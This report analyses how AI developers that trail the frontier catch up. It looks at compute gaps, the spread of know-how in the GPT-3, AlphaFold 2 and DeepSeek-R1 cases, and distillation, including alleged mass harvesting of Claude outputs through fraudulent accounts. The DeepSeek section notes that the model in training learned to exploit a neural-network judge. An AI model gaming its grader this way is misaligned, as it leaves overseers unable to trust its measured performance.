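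Z.ai's own record offers another check. If money goes ten times as far each year and the follower has no advantage, a tenfold gap means a lag of twelve months. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about six months behind, which corresponds to a gap of only 3.2-fold (√10), so Z.ai seems to have made up a factor of about three. If money went 3 or 20 times as far each year instead, that factor would be about six or two. The estimate agrees with Ho's view that followers recover part of the gap. It is probably too low, because Z.ai's spending alone was less than a tenth of Anthropic's.

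The argument is weakest as a guide to how large the gap will be. In April 2026, Ho guessed that the gap hadn't changed much. He thought that American data centres could widen it in the near term, and that the gap between American and Chinese AI was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. This comparison covers only one site in each country, but it fits Ho's view. Ho also notes that leaders can run more and better AI researchers, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

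Even if Ho is right on every count, he has shown only that followers will probably stay behind the frontier. A company that always trails the leaders by six months still gets every capability they reach.

### Methods that pay off only in large runs

Some methods help developers with large budgets more, which seems to strengthen Ho's case. The main example is the transformer, whose advantage over the older LSTM grows with the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from their experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to estimate that better methods made training at the frontier 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. For training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives in ten years.

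Gundlach and colleagues conclude that small developers have gained much less from better methods than large ones. But a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a size at which the transformer helped little, costs less than two cents at $2 per chip-hour. The small group with $800,000 can afford about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP that Gundlach and colleagues use for the frontier trend in 2023. So even the poorly funded groups that could build AGI can afford runs far larger than those in which the transformer helped little.

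When a training method saves more at higher capability levels, a follower trying to match a leader's model gets the saving that applies at the leader's level, as long as their run is big enough for the method to work. Compared with the LSTM, the transformer cut training costs 7.9-fold at an easy level of text prediction and 29-fold at a harder one. Such methods can therefore widen the gap at the frontier while also making a fixed level cheaper to reach.

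Beyond the transformer, there is little direct evidence for methods that need scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested two methods they expected to help mainly in large models. Both change how a model relates each token to earlier ones. In a model with about 50 million weights, the methods were only 52% and 67% as efficient in training as the standard design. With 110 million weights, they reached 96% and 93%. The rise fits the theory that these methods need scale, but neither saved training compute at either size, and both models were tiny. Three of the methods that were expected to work equally well at any size together cut training compute 3.5-fold in the smaller model but only 1.8-fold in the larger.

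A follower cut off from better data and larger runs would have a harder time catching up. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress in methods at about 1.6× a year when data and model size stay fixed. With chips also getting 1.3× cheaper a year, a thousandfold gap would take more than nine years to close.

### A fixed level and a moving frontier

Followers can reach any fixed level of capability even if they always remain behind the frontier. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found evidence of both patterns among 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

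At the frontier, compute contributed more to performance than shared methods did. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the training compute of the top-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry improved 7.5-fold. Compute accounted for an estimated 77% of the top model's performance at the start of that period and 88% at the end. A developer without access to similar amounts of compute would have fallen behind.

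They then looked at the least compute used to train a model that scored at least 15% after correcting for lucky guesses. This fell 50-fold among ten major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when they included small developers. A score of 15% is a low bar, and some small models may have been trained specifically for such tests, so the larger figure is a poor guide to what AGI would cost. Still, it is clear that compute determined which developers led, while better methods let others reach the level of earlier leading models.

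Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, count models in the same two ways, against a fixed compute threshold and relative to the largest training run. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning forecast 165 by the end of 2028, more than five times as many, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306. But they expect the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run to hardly change, with a median forecast of 14 to 16 a year. One developer can release several models, so neither figure is a count of developers. Because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, the number of models past a fixed *capability* should grow faster than the number past a fixed amount of compute.

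Pilz and colleagues answer both questions. Their access effect concerns a fixed level of capability, and their performance effect concerns the frontier. Ho's argument and the case for convergence in *Meek Models* both concern the frontier, but the *Meek Models* case depends on a measure with a limit.

Yudkowsky's claim about AGI concerns only how soon others reach a fixed level, that of the leader's first AGI, even if the leader has built something much stronger by then. Ho's conclusion is therefore no objection to it, and showing that followers never catch up with the leader would not refute it. The claim could be refuted if followers took a long time to reach that fixed level, which might happen if the leader had far more compute when it built AGI or kept its methods and data private.

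An analyst can sort out a claim about the gap by asking three things:

1. Is the claim about reaching a stated level, or about matching whoever is best at the time?
2. Does the measure have a limit? A shrinking gap between scores of 95% and 97% may only mean that the test is too easy.
3. Which compute gap does the estimate use? It should compare what each side can put into a training run, at the date when the leader reaches the capability.

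The most common error is confusing the first two kinds of claim. People who expect leaders to stay ahead may conclude that only the leaders will have dangerous capabilities, and people who see followers pass the leaders' old levels may conclude that the leaders' advantage is disappearing.

The leaders' advantage matters again once several actors have AGI, if the harm one of them can do depends on how strong the others are. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models for defence, such as by finding and repairing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But they doubt that this works in every field, since even a very capable protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. In such a field, a follower who reaches the dangerous level is a threat however far ahead the leader is.

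## Tracing know-how through publication and staff movement

The waiting times for a tenfold or thousandfold compute gap assume that followers can use a better training method as soon as somebody has invented it. In practice, followers first have to find out that the method exists and then get it to work. How long this takes depends on which of four kinds of knowledge they lack:

- **That it can be done.** Somebody has reached the capability, so the money and effort are unlikely to be wasted.
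- **The main idea.** This is the approach in a sentence or two, such as rewarding a model for correct answers after long reasoning.
- **The recipe.** This covers the settings, the mix of data, the order of the stages, and what the developer tried without success.
- **Practical skill.** Engineers have to keep a run going across thousands of chips, notice when it is failing and work out why.

| Kind of knowledge | How followers get it | How a leader can hold it back |
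|---|---|---|
| That it can be done | Product launches, demonstrations, published scores | Keep the model secret |
| The main idea | Papers, talks, a line in an announcement, gossip | Announce results without methods |
| The recipe | Technical reports, released code, staff who change employers | Stop publishing details |
| Practical skill | Staff who change employers, their own practice, and to some extent released tools | Keep the staff |

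A company that sells a model reveals the first kind of knowledge on launch day. It can keep the other kinds secret for longer, and three well-documented cases give some idea of how much longer.

### GPT-3: a published recipe that few could use

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study Ben Cottier finished in late 2022, examines how others came to build models like OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI published GPT-3's design and training settings in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months later. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 itself was Meta's OPT-175B in May 2022, after 23 months. Its accuracy was about 2% lower than GPT-3's on average across 14 benchmarks.

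Cottier thinks Google and DeepMind lacked only the first kind of knowledge. They already had the engineers, data and chips, but hadn't realised how useful such a model would be or how predictably larger models improve. For everybody else, the main obstacle was compute, followed by expertise. He estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Including experiments and failed attempts, he estimates totals of $49 million and $6 million.

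Money could make up for some missing skill. Cottier estimates that with a total compute budget of $2 million, only the best three to seven AI labs could have copied GPT-3 in 2022. With $10 million, a team could have afforded more failures and less efficient training, so about four people would have been enough if they had a combined two years' experience training models with at least a billion weights.

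He also estimated how much time followers saved or lost depending on what was published. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to copy GPT-3 but only got as far as a smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B. Using OpenAI's published settings saved it about a month. The lack of public training code delayed it by about two months, and the lack of public data by another four weeks. The missing code delayed Meta, a stronger follower, by only about two weeks.

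These delays are short compared with 23 months. Cottier estimates that the OPT-175B project took 78 days, so most of the 23 months had passed before Meta's team started work. Counting from the leader's publication therefore includes the time the follower took to decide to start, as well as the time it took to learn. Deciding took a long time in 2020, when few people believed in large language models, and probably takes much less now that companies watch each other's launches closely.

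Cottier's figures are one researcher's estimates from nine similar models, and he has low confidence in many of the estimates. They are still a rough guide to the relative size of the obstacles.

### AlphaFold 2: five ideas and no recipe

AlphaFold 2 is a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In December 2020 it easily won CASP14, a biennial blind test of structure prediction. DeepMind outlined its approach at the conference but published no method. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had come second, set out to match AlphaFold 2. GeekWire quoted Baker as saying, "Our work is really based on their advances."

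Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list what outsiders had learned from the conference:

1. The system started from raw comparisons of related protein sequences, where earlier systems had used statistics drawn from them.
2. It used attention, the mechanism at the heart of the transformer, to relate distant parts of the protein.
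3. It passed information back and forth between a sequence track and a track for the distances between amino acids.
4. It then refined the positions of the atoms directly in three dimensions.
5. DeepMind trained all these parts together, from the input sequence to the final shape.

This described the main idea in some detail but not how to build the system, so Baek and colleagues had to experiment to find out how the parts of the network should exchange information. Their first version had two tracks and clearly beat the laboratory's older system. They then added a third track for the three-dimensional structure, which gave the best results of any design they tried, and named the system RoseTTAFold.

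The RoseTTAFold server entered a continuous blind test on 15 May 2021, about five and a half months after the CASP14 conference. The RoseTTAFold paper came out on 15 July, the same day as DeepMind's own full account of AlphaFold 2. On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% for similarity to the true structures and AlphaFold 2 about 90%, according to figures that Anson Ho of Epoch AI read off the published charts. Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, or 64 chips for four weeks, and AlphaFold 2 about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

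Missing know-how can't explain the whole ten-point difference. Baek and colleagues' chips had too little memory for larger models or for training on large proteins whole. DeepMind also used several chips for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold made one pass through the network, which took about ten minutes for a smaller protein. The researchers had also been runners-up in the same contest, so unlike typical newcomers, they already had most of the practical skill.

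Followers got closer once they had the full method. *OpenProteinSet* retrained AlphaFold 2 by following DeepMind's published procedure. On 90 test cases from the next CASP, the retrained version scored 73.8 and the original 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. The run used protein data up to December 2021, so it took place at least a year after DeepMind's win. It used DeepMind's weights for one step because training the whole system from scratch would have cost too much.

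### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) said that large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for success, had taught the model to make good use of its chain of thought, the working it writes before an answer. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI gave little explicit information about the training, and observers guessed that it had used human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning from users. One of its stated reasons was competitive advantage, which Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took to mean stopping others from training on it.

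Followers therefore knew that reasoning models worked, and roughly why. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. Its researchers describe the steps in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

1. They started from DeepSeek-V3, a model the company had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.
2. They gave it questions whose answers a program can check. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The method, called GRPO, came from an earlier DeepSeek paper.
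3. After 10,400 training steps, the model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. It had seen no human examples of reasoning in this stage.
4. The result, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. To fix this, the researchers went back to DeepSeek-V3 and trained it on a few thousand cleaned-up examples, then on more reinforcement learning and a broader set of data.

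Published figures are enough to estimate the compute. DeepSeek-V3 activates 37 billion weights at a time and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, written soon after the release, estimates that the first reinforcement learning stage took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek's first account didn't state how many questions and answers went into each step, so Epoch AI assumed 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, based on the company's earlier work.

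In the longer version of the paper, the researchers give 32 questions and 16 answers. Putting these numbers and 10,400 steps into Epoch AI's formula gives about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of the original estimate. Even if the answers were four times as long as Epoch AI assumed, the stage would have used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining. The total would be a little under Epoch AI's round figure of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

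Its guess for o1, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is based on the assumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for the reasoning stage. If so, most of the tenfold difference comes from the base models, which makes it evidence of how efficiently DeepSeek pretrained V3 but weak evidence of how much compute it takes to copy o1's new method. The small size of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning stage is better evidence of that, and it suggests that a follower with a good base model mainly lacked know-how.

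How much DeepSeek learned from o1 is uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the company had developed most of the ingredients during 2024 and that a strong base model was most of the difficulty. GRPO predates o1-preview, so DeepSeek may already have been working towards a reasoning model. DeepSeek may also have learned from the output of rival models. Its researchers have denied that R1's success hinged on this, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, but acknowledge that V3's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

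Ho has heard that Anthropic got reasoning to work within about two weeks of the o1 announcement, which is hearsay but which he finds plausible. Anthropic's first reasoning model on sale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out on 24 February 2025, 165 days after o1-preview. If the story is true, Anthropic worked out the method in less than a tenth of that time and spent the rest on training, testing and other launch preparation.

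### What leaders withhold and followers publish

In all of Cottier's cases, developers published the model's design, settings and training process, though some delayed. He estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier. He believes both companies waited partly to slow wide access to a powerful model. In 2022 he was 70% confident that the three leading developers would become more closed. OpenAI's brief account of o1 two years later fits that forecast.

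Epoch AI's model table offers a rough measure of openness, because outsiders usually need a model's size and the amount of its training data to estimate its training compute. In the May 2026 edition, Epoch AI gives no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it labels its figure for GPT-5 "speculative". It gives figures it rates as likely for DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, all Chinese open-weight models. It has none for the newer Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5, though, so an empty cell may also mean that nobody has made the estimate yet.

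DeepSeek is the clearest example of an open follower. Besides the settings for each stage of R1, its researchers published the make-up of the reinforcement learning data:

| Type of task | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 |
| Programming contests | 17,000 |
| Repairing faulty code | 8,000 |
| Science | 22,000 |
| Logic | 15,000 |
| General requests, for helpfulness | 66,000 |

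DeepSeek's engineers also described the four software modules that ran the training and reported what went wrong. For example, when they used another neural network to judge answers to reasoning questions, the model learned to exploit the judge, so they switched to fixed rules. Reports like this can save a follower from running an expensive experiment. In a separate paper, described in *How DeepSeek Did It*, they explained the hardware and software choices behind V3 and R1.

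Cottier describes a "diffusion cascade", in which published tools, smaller models and descriptions of methods each make the next model easier to build, even if nobody releases the model itself. A leader that withholds its training method therefore can't be sure of keeping it secret, because a follower who works it out may publish it. OpenAI said little about how it trained o1, but four months later anyone could read how to train a model of nearly the same ability.

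The leaders can also read the followers' papers. Ho names GRPO and DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention as important inventions by a company with little compute. DeepMind, one of the leaders, published a finding in 2022 about how to balance a model's size against its training data. Cottier estimates that this cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 about threefold. Publication thus has both an access effect and a performance effect. If the leaders publish less while the followers go on publishing, ideas will flow mostly towards the leaders.

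### What people take with them

Practical skill is hard to write down, so it spreads mainly when people change jobs. Former OpenAI employees, including some who had built GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021. One unconfirmed guess is that Anthropic matched GPT-3 internally by the middle of that year, about six months after its founding. If so, it was roughly a year ahead of OPT-175B, whose developers also had the published GPT-3 paper and worked at a much richer company. In June 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the lead on the ECI.

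Later companies had mixed results, and experienced staff evidently don't bring everything a new developer needs. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with researchers from several leading developers, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 came within a point of the best ECI score. But by Epoch AI's speculative estimates, Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much training compute as GPT-5, which scored higher. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, still needed Kimi K2.5 to generate some of its early training data.

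Meta made the largest attempt to buy know-how when it hired heavily in 2025, including from its rivals, for a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 7 April 2026, Ho wrote that the results remained to be seen, and Meta released Muse Spark the next day. The model scored 155.1 on the ECI, compared with 157.7 for GPT-5.4 Pro, 156.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 156.1 for GPT-5.4. Roughly nine months after the hiring, Meta was two months behind the leaders.

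Meta had been even closer to the frontier with Llama 3.1-405B, a year before the hires. It then fell back, and reportedly discussed abandoning the largest version of Llama 4. The new staff may have brought it back, but so may its large supply of chips, two more years of published methods or the staff who were already there.

In most cases, the effect of hiring from a leader is hard to separate from other causes. Companies that hire from leaders usually raise their spending at the same time, and the methods the new staff know may become public within months. Researchers may also prefer to join companies that are already improving. A fair test would compare two followers with similar compute and similar access to published work, only one of which had hired from a leader. The closest example is Anthropic and Meta's efforts to match GPT-3, but the two companies differed in many other ways, and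 the date when Anthropic matched it is a guess.

Staff also move towards the leaders, many of them from universities and smaller developers. Ho estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, he estimates that American pay is still about twice as high. Other researchers leave the leaders for smaller companies, such as Mistral AI in France, so staff movement could widen or narrow the gap overall.

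Public data on these moves come mostly from the author lists of research papers. An analyst can look for people credited on a leader's technical report and later on a follower's. This method finds only people whom both companies credit, and it shows only that a move happened sometime between the two papers. It doesn't show what people knew when they left, which matters more than how many moved. One engineer who has run a large reinforcement learning job may help a follower more than ten who haven't. Author lists also don't help identify employees who take secrets unlawfully.

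### A follower with few staff from the leaders

DeepSeek is the best evidence that a follower does not need to hire from leaders. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers, using OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American one, 31 of them for just one year.

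In June 2026 the Hoover Institution extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. The share who had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions was 53.5% (145 of 271), slightly lower than before. Ten of the 31 people who signed all seven papers were in this group.

Most of the American institutions in the 2025 study were universities or research hospitals, so even among the minority of DeepSeek researchers with American experience, most had not worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. DeepSeek's researchers must have learned to carry out large training runs largely by doing it, with the help of published work. DeepSeek also seems to have kept these researchers. In the longer version of the R1 paper, asterisks mark five of the almost 200 authors as having left the team, and none of the five is among the 18 core contributors.

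The career data look wrong for some DeepSeek authors, whom the 2025 study lists as currently employed by a children's hospital or a drug company in the United States. OpenAlex may have merged their records with those of other researchers of the same name, which would make the share of authors with purely Chinese careers look smaller than it is.

The study is also weak evidence on whether America keeps the researchers it trains. The Hoover Institution found that 70.3% of the authors who had worked in more than one country ended up in China, but the sample consists of people who worked for a Chinese company, so a high figure is to be expected. Ho writes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

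### Estimating the delay

The delay from missing know-how has three parts:

delay = time to learn that the capability exists + time to work out the method + time for a new training run

The first part is close to zero if the leader announces the model, and otherwise lasts for as long as the leader keeps it secret. For the last part, Epoch AI's Ho uses three months as an illustration. The middle part has to come from past cases:

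| Case | What followers knew at the start | Total time | Time to work out the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reasoning models | Reinforcement learning on reasoning works | – | About 2 weeks, by hearsay |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The same | 4.3 months | At most 4.3 months |
| RoseTTAFold | Five design ideas | 5.5 months | About 4.5 months, with a weaker result |

Adding three months for the run gives a delay of about 3.5 to 7.5 months for a skilled follower with enough compute, close to the three-to-eight-month range for GLM-5.2. The match lends the estimate some support but could be a coincidence, since Z.ai had less compute than the leaders and could also have learned from their models' outputs.

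The estimate needs adjusting to the case:

- **The follower already has a suitable base model.** The three months shrink to the length of the post-training. DeepSeek could build R1 in 130 days partly because it was pretraining V3 anyway.
- **The follower has hired people who have used the method.** The time to work it out is probably nearer two weeks than four months.
- **The follower is inexperienced.** EleutherAI lost four times as long as Meta to the same missing code, so the middle part could be several times longer.
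- **The leader says nothing.** Followers then have to discover the method for themselves. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI hadn't published its work on GPT-3, another developer would have got there in about six months, with a 90% interval from one to 18. With a three-month run, the delay is about nine months, and could be anything from four to 21.

A follower can study the method while it waits for the compute needed to fall within its reach, so the know-how delay shouldn't simply be added to that wait. If the compute needed falls 10× a year, the large follower with a tenfold compute gap waits a year before it can start the run. Even if the method takes 4.5 months to work out, that fits within the year, and the follower has its model after 15 months, including the run. The small group with a thousandfold gap waits three years and finishes after 39 months, whether the method took it two weeks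 or two years to work out.

Secrecy can still delay such followers, because the yearly fall in the compute they need depends partly on new methods becoming known. If less publication slowed that fall from 10× to 3× a year, both followers would wait about twice as long until their compute was enough.

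## Estimating what distillation gives a follower

Even if a leader stops publishing its methods and keeps its staff, selling access to its model still supplies examples of what the model can do. A follower can train on those examples without knowing how the leader produced the abilities they show.

The follower works in four steps:

1. Collect or write questions that call for the skill it wants.
2. Put them to the stronger model, the *teacher*, often several times each.
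3. Throw out wrong, unreadable or repetitive answers.
4. Train its own model, the *student*, to produce the answers that remain.

### What a follower can collect

In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If a teacher asked for Australia's capital gives "Canberra" 95% and "Sydney" 4%, the student learns both figures. A follower who sees only the finished text learns that the teacher wrote "Canberra". Training lowers one of these two errors:

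error from probabilities = −Σ p_teacher(x) × log p_student(x), added up over every possible next token x

error from text = −log p_student(the token the teacher wrote)

If the teacher model answers the same question many times, the student's average error measured against those answers approaches its error measured against the teacher's probabilities. A follower without the probabilities can therefore make up for them with more text.

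The teacher's text is much more useful for training if it includes its reasoning, because a student model trained only on the answers to hard problems has to learn the steps without examples.

| What the student learns from | Who holds the teacher's weights | Who buys access to a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | Gets them all | Rarely gets any, and then only for the likeliest few tokens |
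| Sampled text | Gets it | Gets it |
| Written-out reasoning | Gets it | Usually gets a summary |

Followers also use teacher models for work other than imitation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes Chinese developers using its model Claude to grade their own models' answers and to write tasks for reinforcement learning. In these cases the student isn't trained on the teacher's solutions, but the teacher still saves the follower a lot of labour.

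### What passed from DeepSeek-R1 to smaller models

DeepSeek ran the best public experiment on distillation. Its researchers had an intermediate version of R1 write several answers to each reasoning question, kept the correct ones, and dropped those whose reasoning mixed languages or was hard to read. With general requests added, the set came to 804,745 examples averaging about 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. They then trained six smaller models on it, four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama family, without reinforcement learning.

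Epoch AI says the student models learned from R1's full output probabilities, but the researchers report ordinary training on written examples. The result is therefore a fair guide to what a customer could do with the same text, if the reasoning were available to the customer.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports these percentage scores. AIME is a hard American school maths competition, MATH is a set of easier competition problems, GPQA tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

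| Model | Weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5 distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 distilled from R1 | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5 distilled from R1 | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5 distilled from R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
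| Qwen2.5, reinforcement learning alone | 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | – | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Even the smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH and beat GPT-4o. On GPQA, a science test, it scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Harder mathematics didn't transfer well either, as the smallest student kept barely a third of R1's score on AIME. MATH was nearly too easy for R1, so its scores could show little difference between teacher and student.

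The row for reinforcement learning alone is a better baseline for measuring what the teacher contributed. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-weight base model for over 10,000 steps without R1's answers. That model scored 91.6% on MATH, so R1's answers added only about three points to the distilled model's score. On AIME, R1's answers closed 78% of the gap between the model trained without a teacher and R1, compared with 66% in programming and 43% in science.

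The training set helps explain the order. By token count, 92% of it was mathematics and code, and about 1% was science. GPQA also depends on facts, and a small model has less room to store them. The 70-billion-weight Llama model, trained on the same examples, did slightly worse than the 32-billion-weight Qwen on AIME but three points better on GPQA. So distillation readily teaches a way of working through problems to a model with enough weights to use it, but broad knowledge has to come mostly from the student's own pretraining.

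### From tokens to compute

A customer could generate the 4.3 billion tokens in R1's examples for about $43,000 at the $10 per million output tokens that Moonshot charges for Kimi K3.1 Pro, or perhaps twice that if the follower has to discard half the answers. One training pass over them with a 32-billion-weight student takes 6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion, or about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This would cost about $1,300 at the chip prices assumed earlier, and it is about 1/4,000 of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3.

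These figures leave out the cost of the student's base model, which Alibaba had already paid. They cover only the cost of adding a skill, and a follower that wants a model as broadly capable as R1 still has to pretrain a large one.

Followers may have collected far more than 4 billion tokens. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax had more than 10 million exchanges with Claude. Anson Ho estimates that if an exchange averages 10,000 tokens, as Nathan Lambert suggested, MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, 23 times as many as in the R1 experiment. According to Epoch AI, Lambert thought this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. The total depends on Lambert's guess about length, and would be about half as large if exchanges averaged 5,355 tokens, as DeepSeek's own examples did.

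To turn all this into a saving in training compute, Ho begins with the R1 experiment. The distilled Qwen models matched others that had used several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA, and on MATH the saving was a hundredfold or more. He distrusts such a wide spread, since it suggests that the answer depends on which test one picks. He therefore asks how much a follower saves if its model must keep about 95% of the original performance across many kinds of task, and finds two rough comparisons:

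- Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper bound.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models they learned from, judging by how fast they run. People shown answers from both preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do clearly worse on some benchmarks, especially those that need a lot of knowledge.

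The two comparisons count tokens and weights, neither of which converts cleanly into FLOP. Ho calls the evidence "shoddy" and reads it as weak support for a saving of several times, but less than tenfold. This agrees with the disadvantage of about threefold that Z.ai seems to have overcome against Anthropic, though better methods may explain part of that.

An analyst can convert the saving into time with the formula for catch-up progress. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor s, and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year, then:

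years saved = log(s) ÷ log(g)

| Yearly factor g | Time saved if s is 3 | Time saved if s is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 12 months | 20 months |
| 6× | 7 months | 12 months |
| 10× | 6 months | 9 months |
| 20× | 4 months | 7 months |

The main choice is which estimate of g to use. Scher's 20× a year includes distilled models, so combining it with s would count the effect of distillation twice. The 6× a year from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* mostly excludes them, so it can be combined with s. At 6× a year, a large follower with a tenfold compute gap waits 15 months without a teacher, or eight months if a teacher cuts the compute it needs threefold. For a small group with a thousandfold gap, the same threefold reduction shortens the wait from 46 months to 39. Both wait seven months less, but that is about half of the large follower's original wait.

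### What the leaders allege

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that it had learned partly from ChatGPT, as FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) recounts. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on China accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' capabilities and of using new methods to get around OpenAI's defences, Taipei Times (2026) reported. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to The News International.

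Anthropic followed eleven days later with numbers. It attributed over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Google also said that February that Chinese companies were harvesting its models' outputs, as Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, notes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, raised the number of accused companies to seven. It covers a different period for each of them, so the daily averages are easier to compare than the totals:

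| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

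Anthropic gave no new count for MiniMax or for SenseTime, which it says bought other users' conversations with Claude from data vendors.

At 10,000 tokens each, Alibaba's exchanges would come to 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. But many exchanges never became training data. Anthropic says that Z.ai used most of its traffic over ten days to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and that Alibaba also had Claude help build its training systems. The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on 8 September that named six Chinese companies and gave a vaguer figure of "billions of tokens" since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

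SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the same agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. The public evidence can't support a claim that strong. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that counts of exchanges don't measure how much of a company's progress came from them. Anthropic says that in its own experiments distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than these, and that a student model could gain dangerous skills in biology or hacking even from data that hardly touched on them. It published no scores from those experiments, and there is reason to want them because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and favours tighter limits on selling chips to China.

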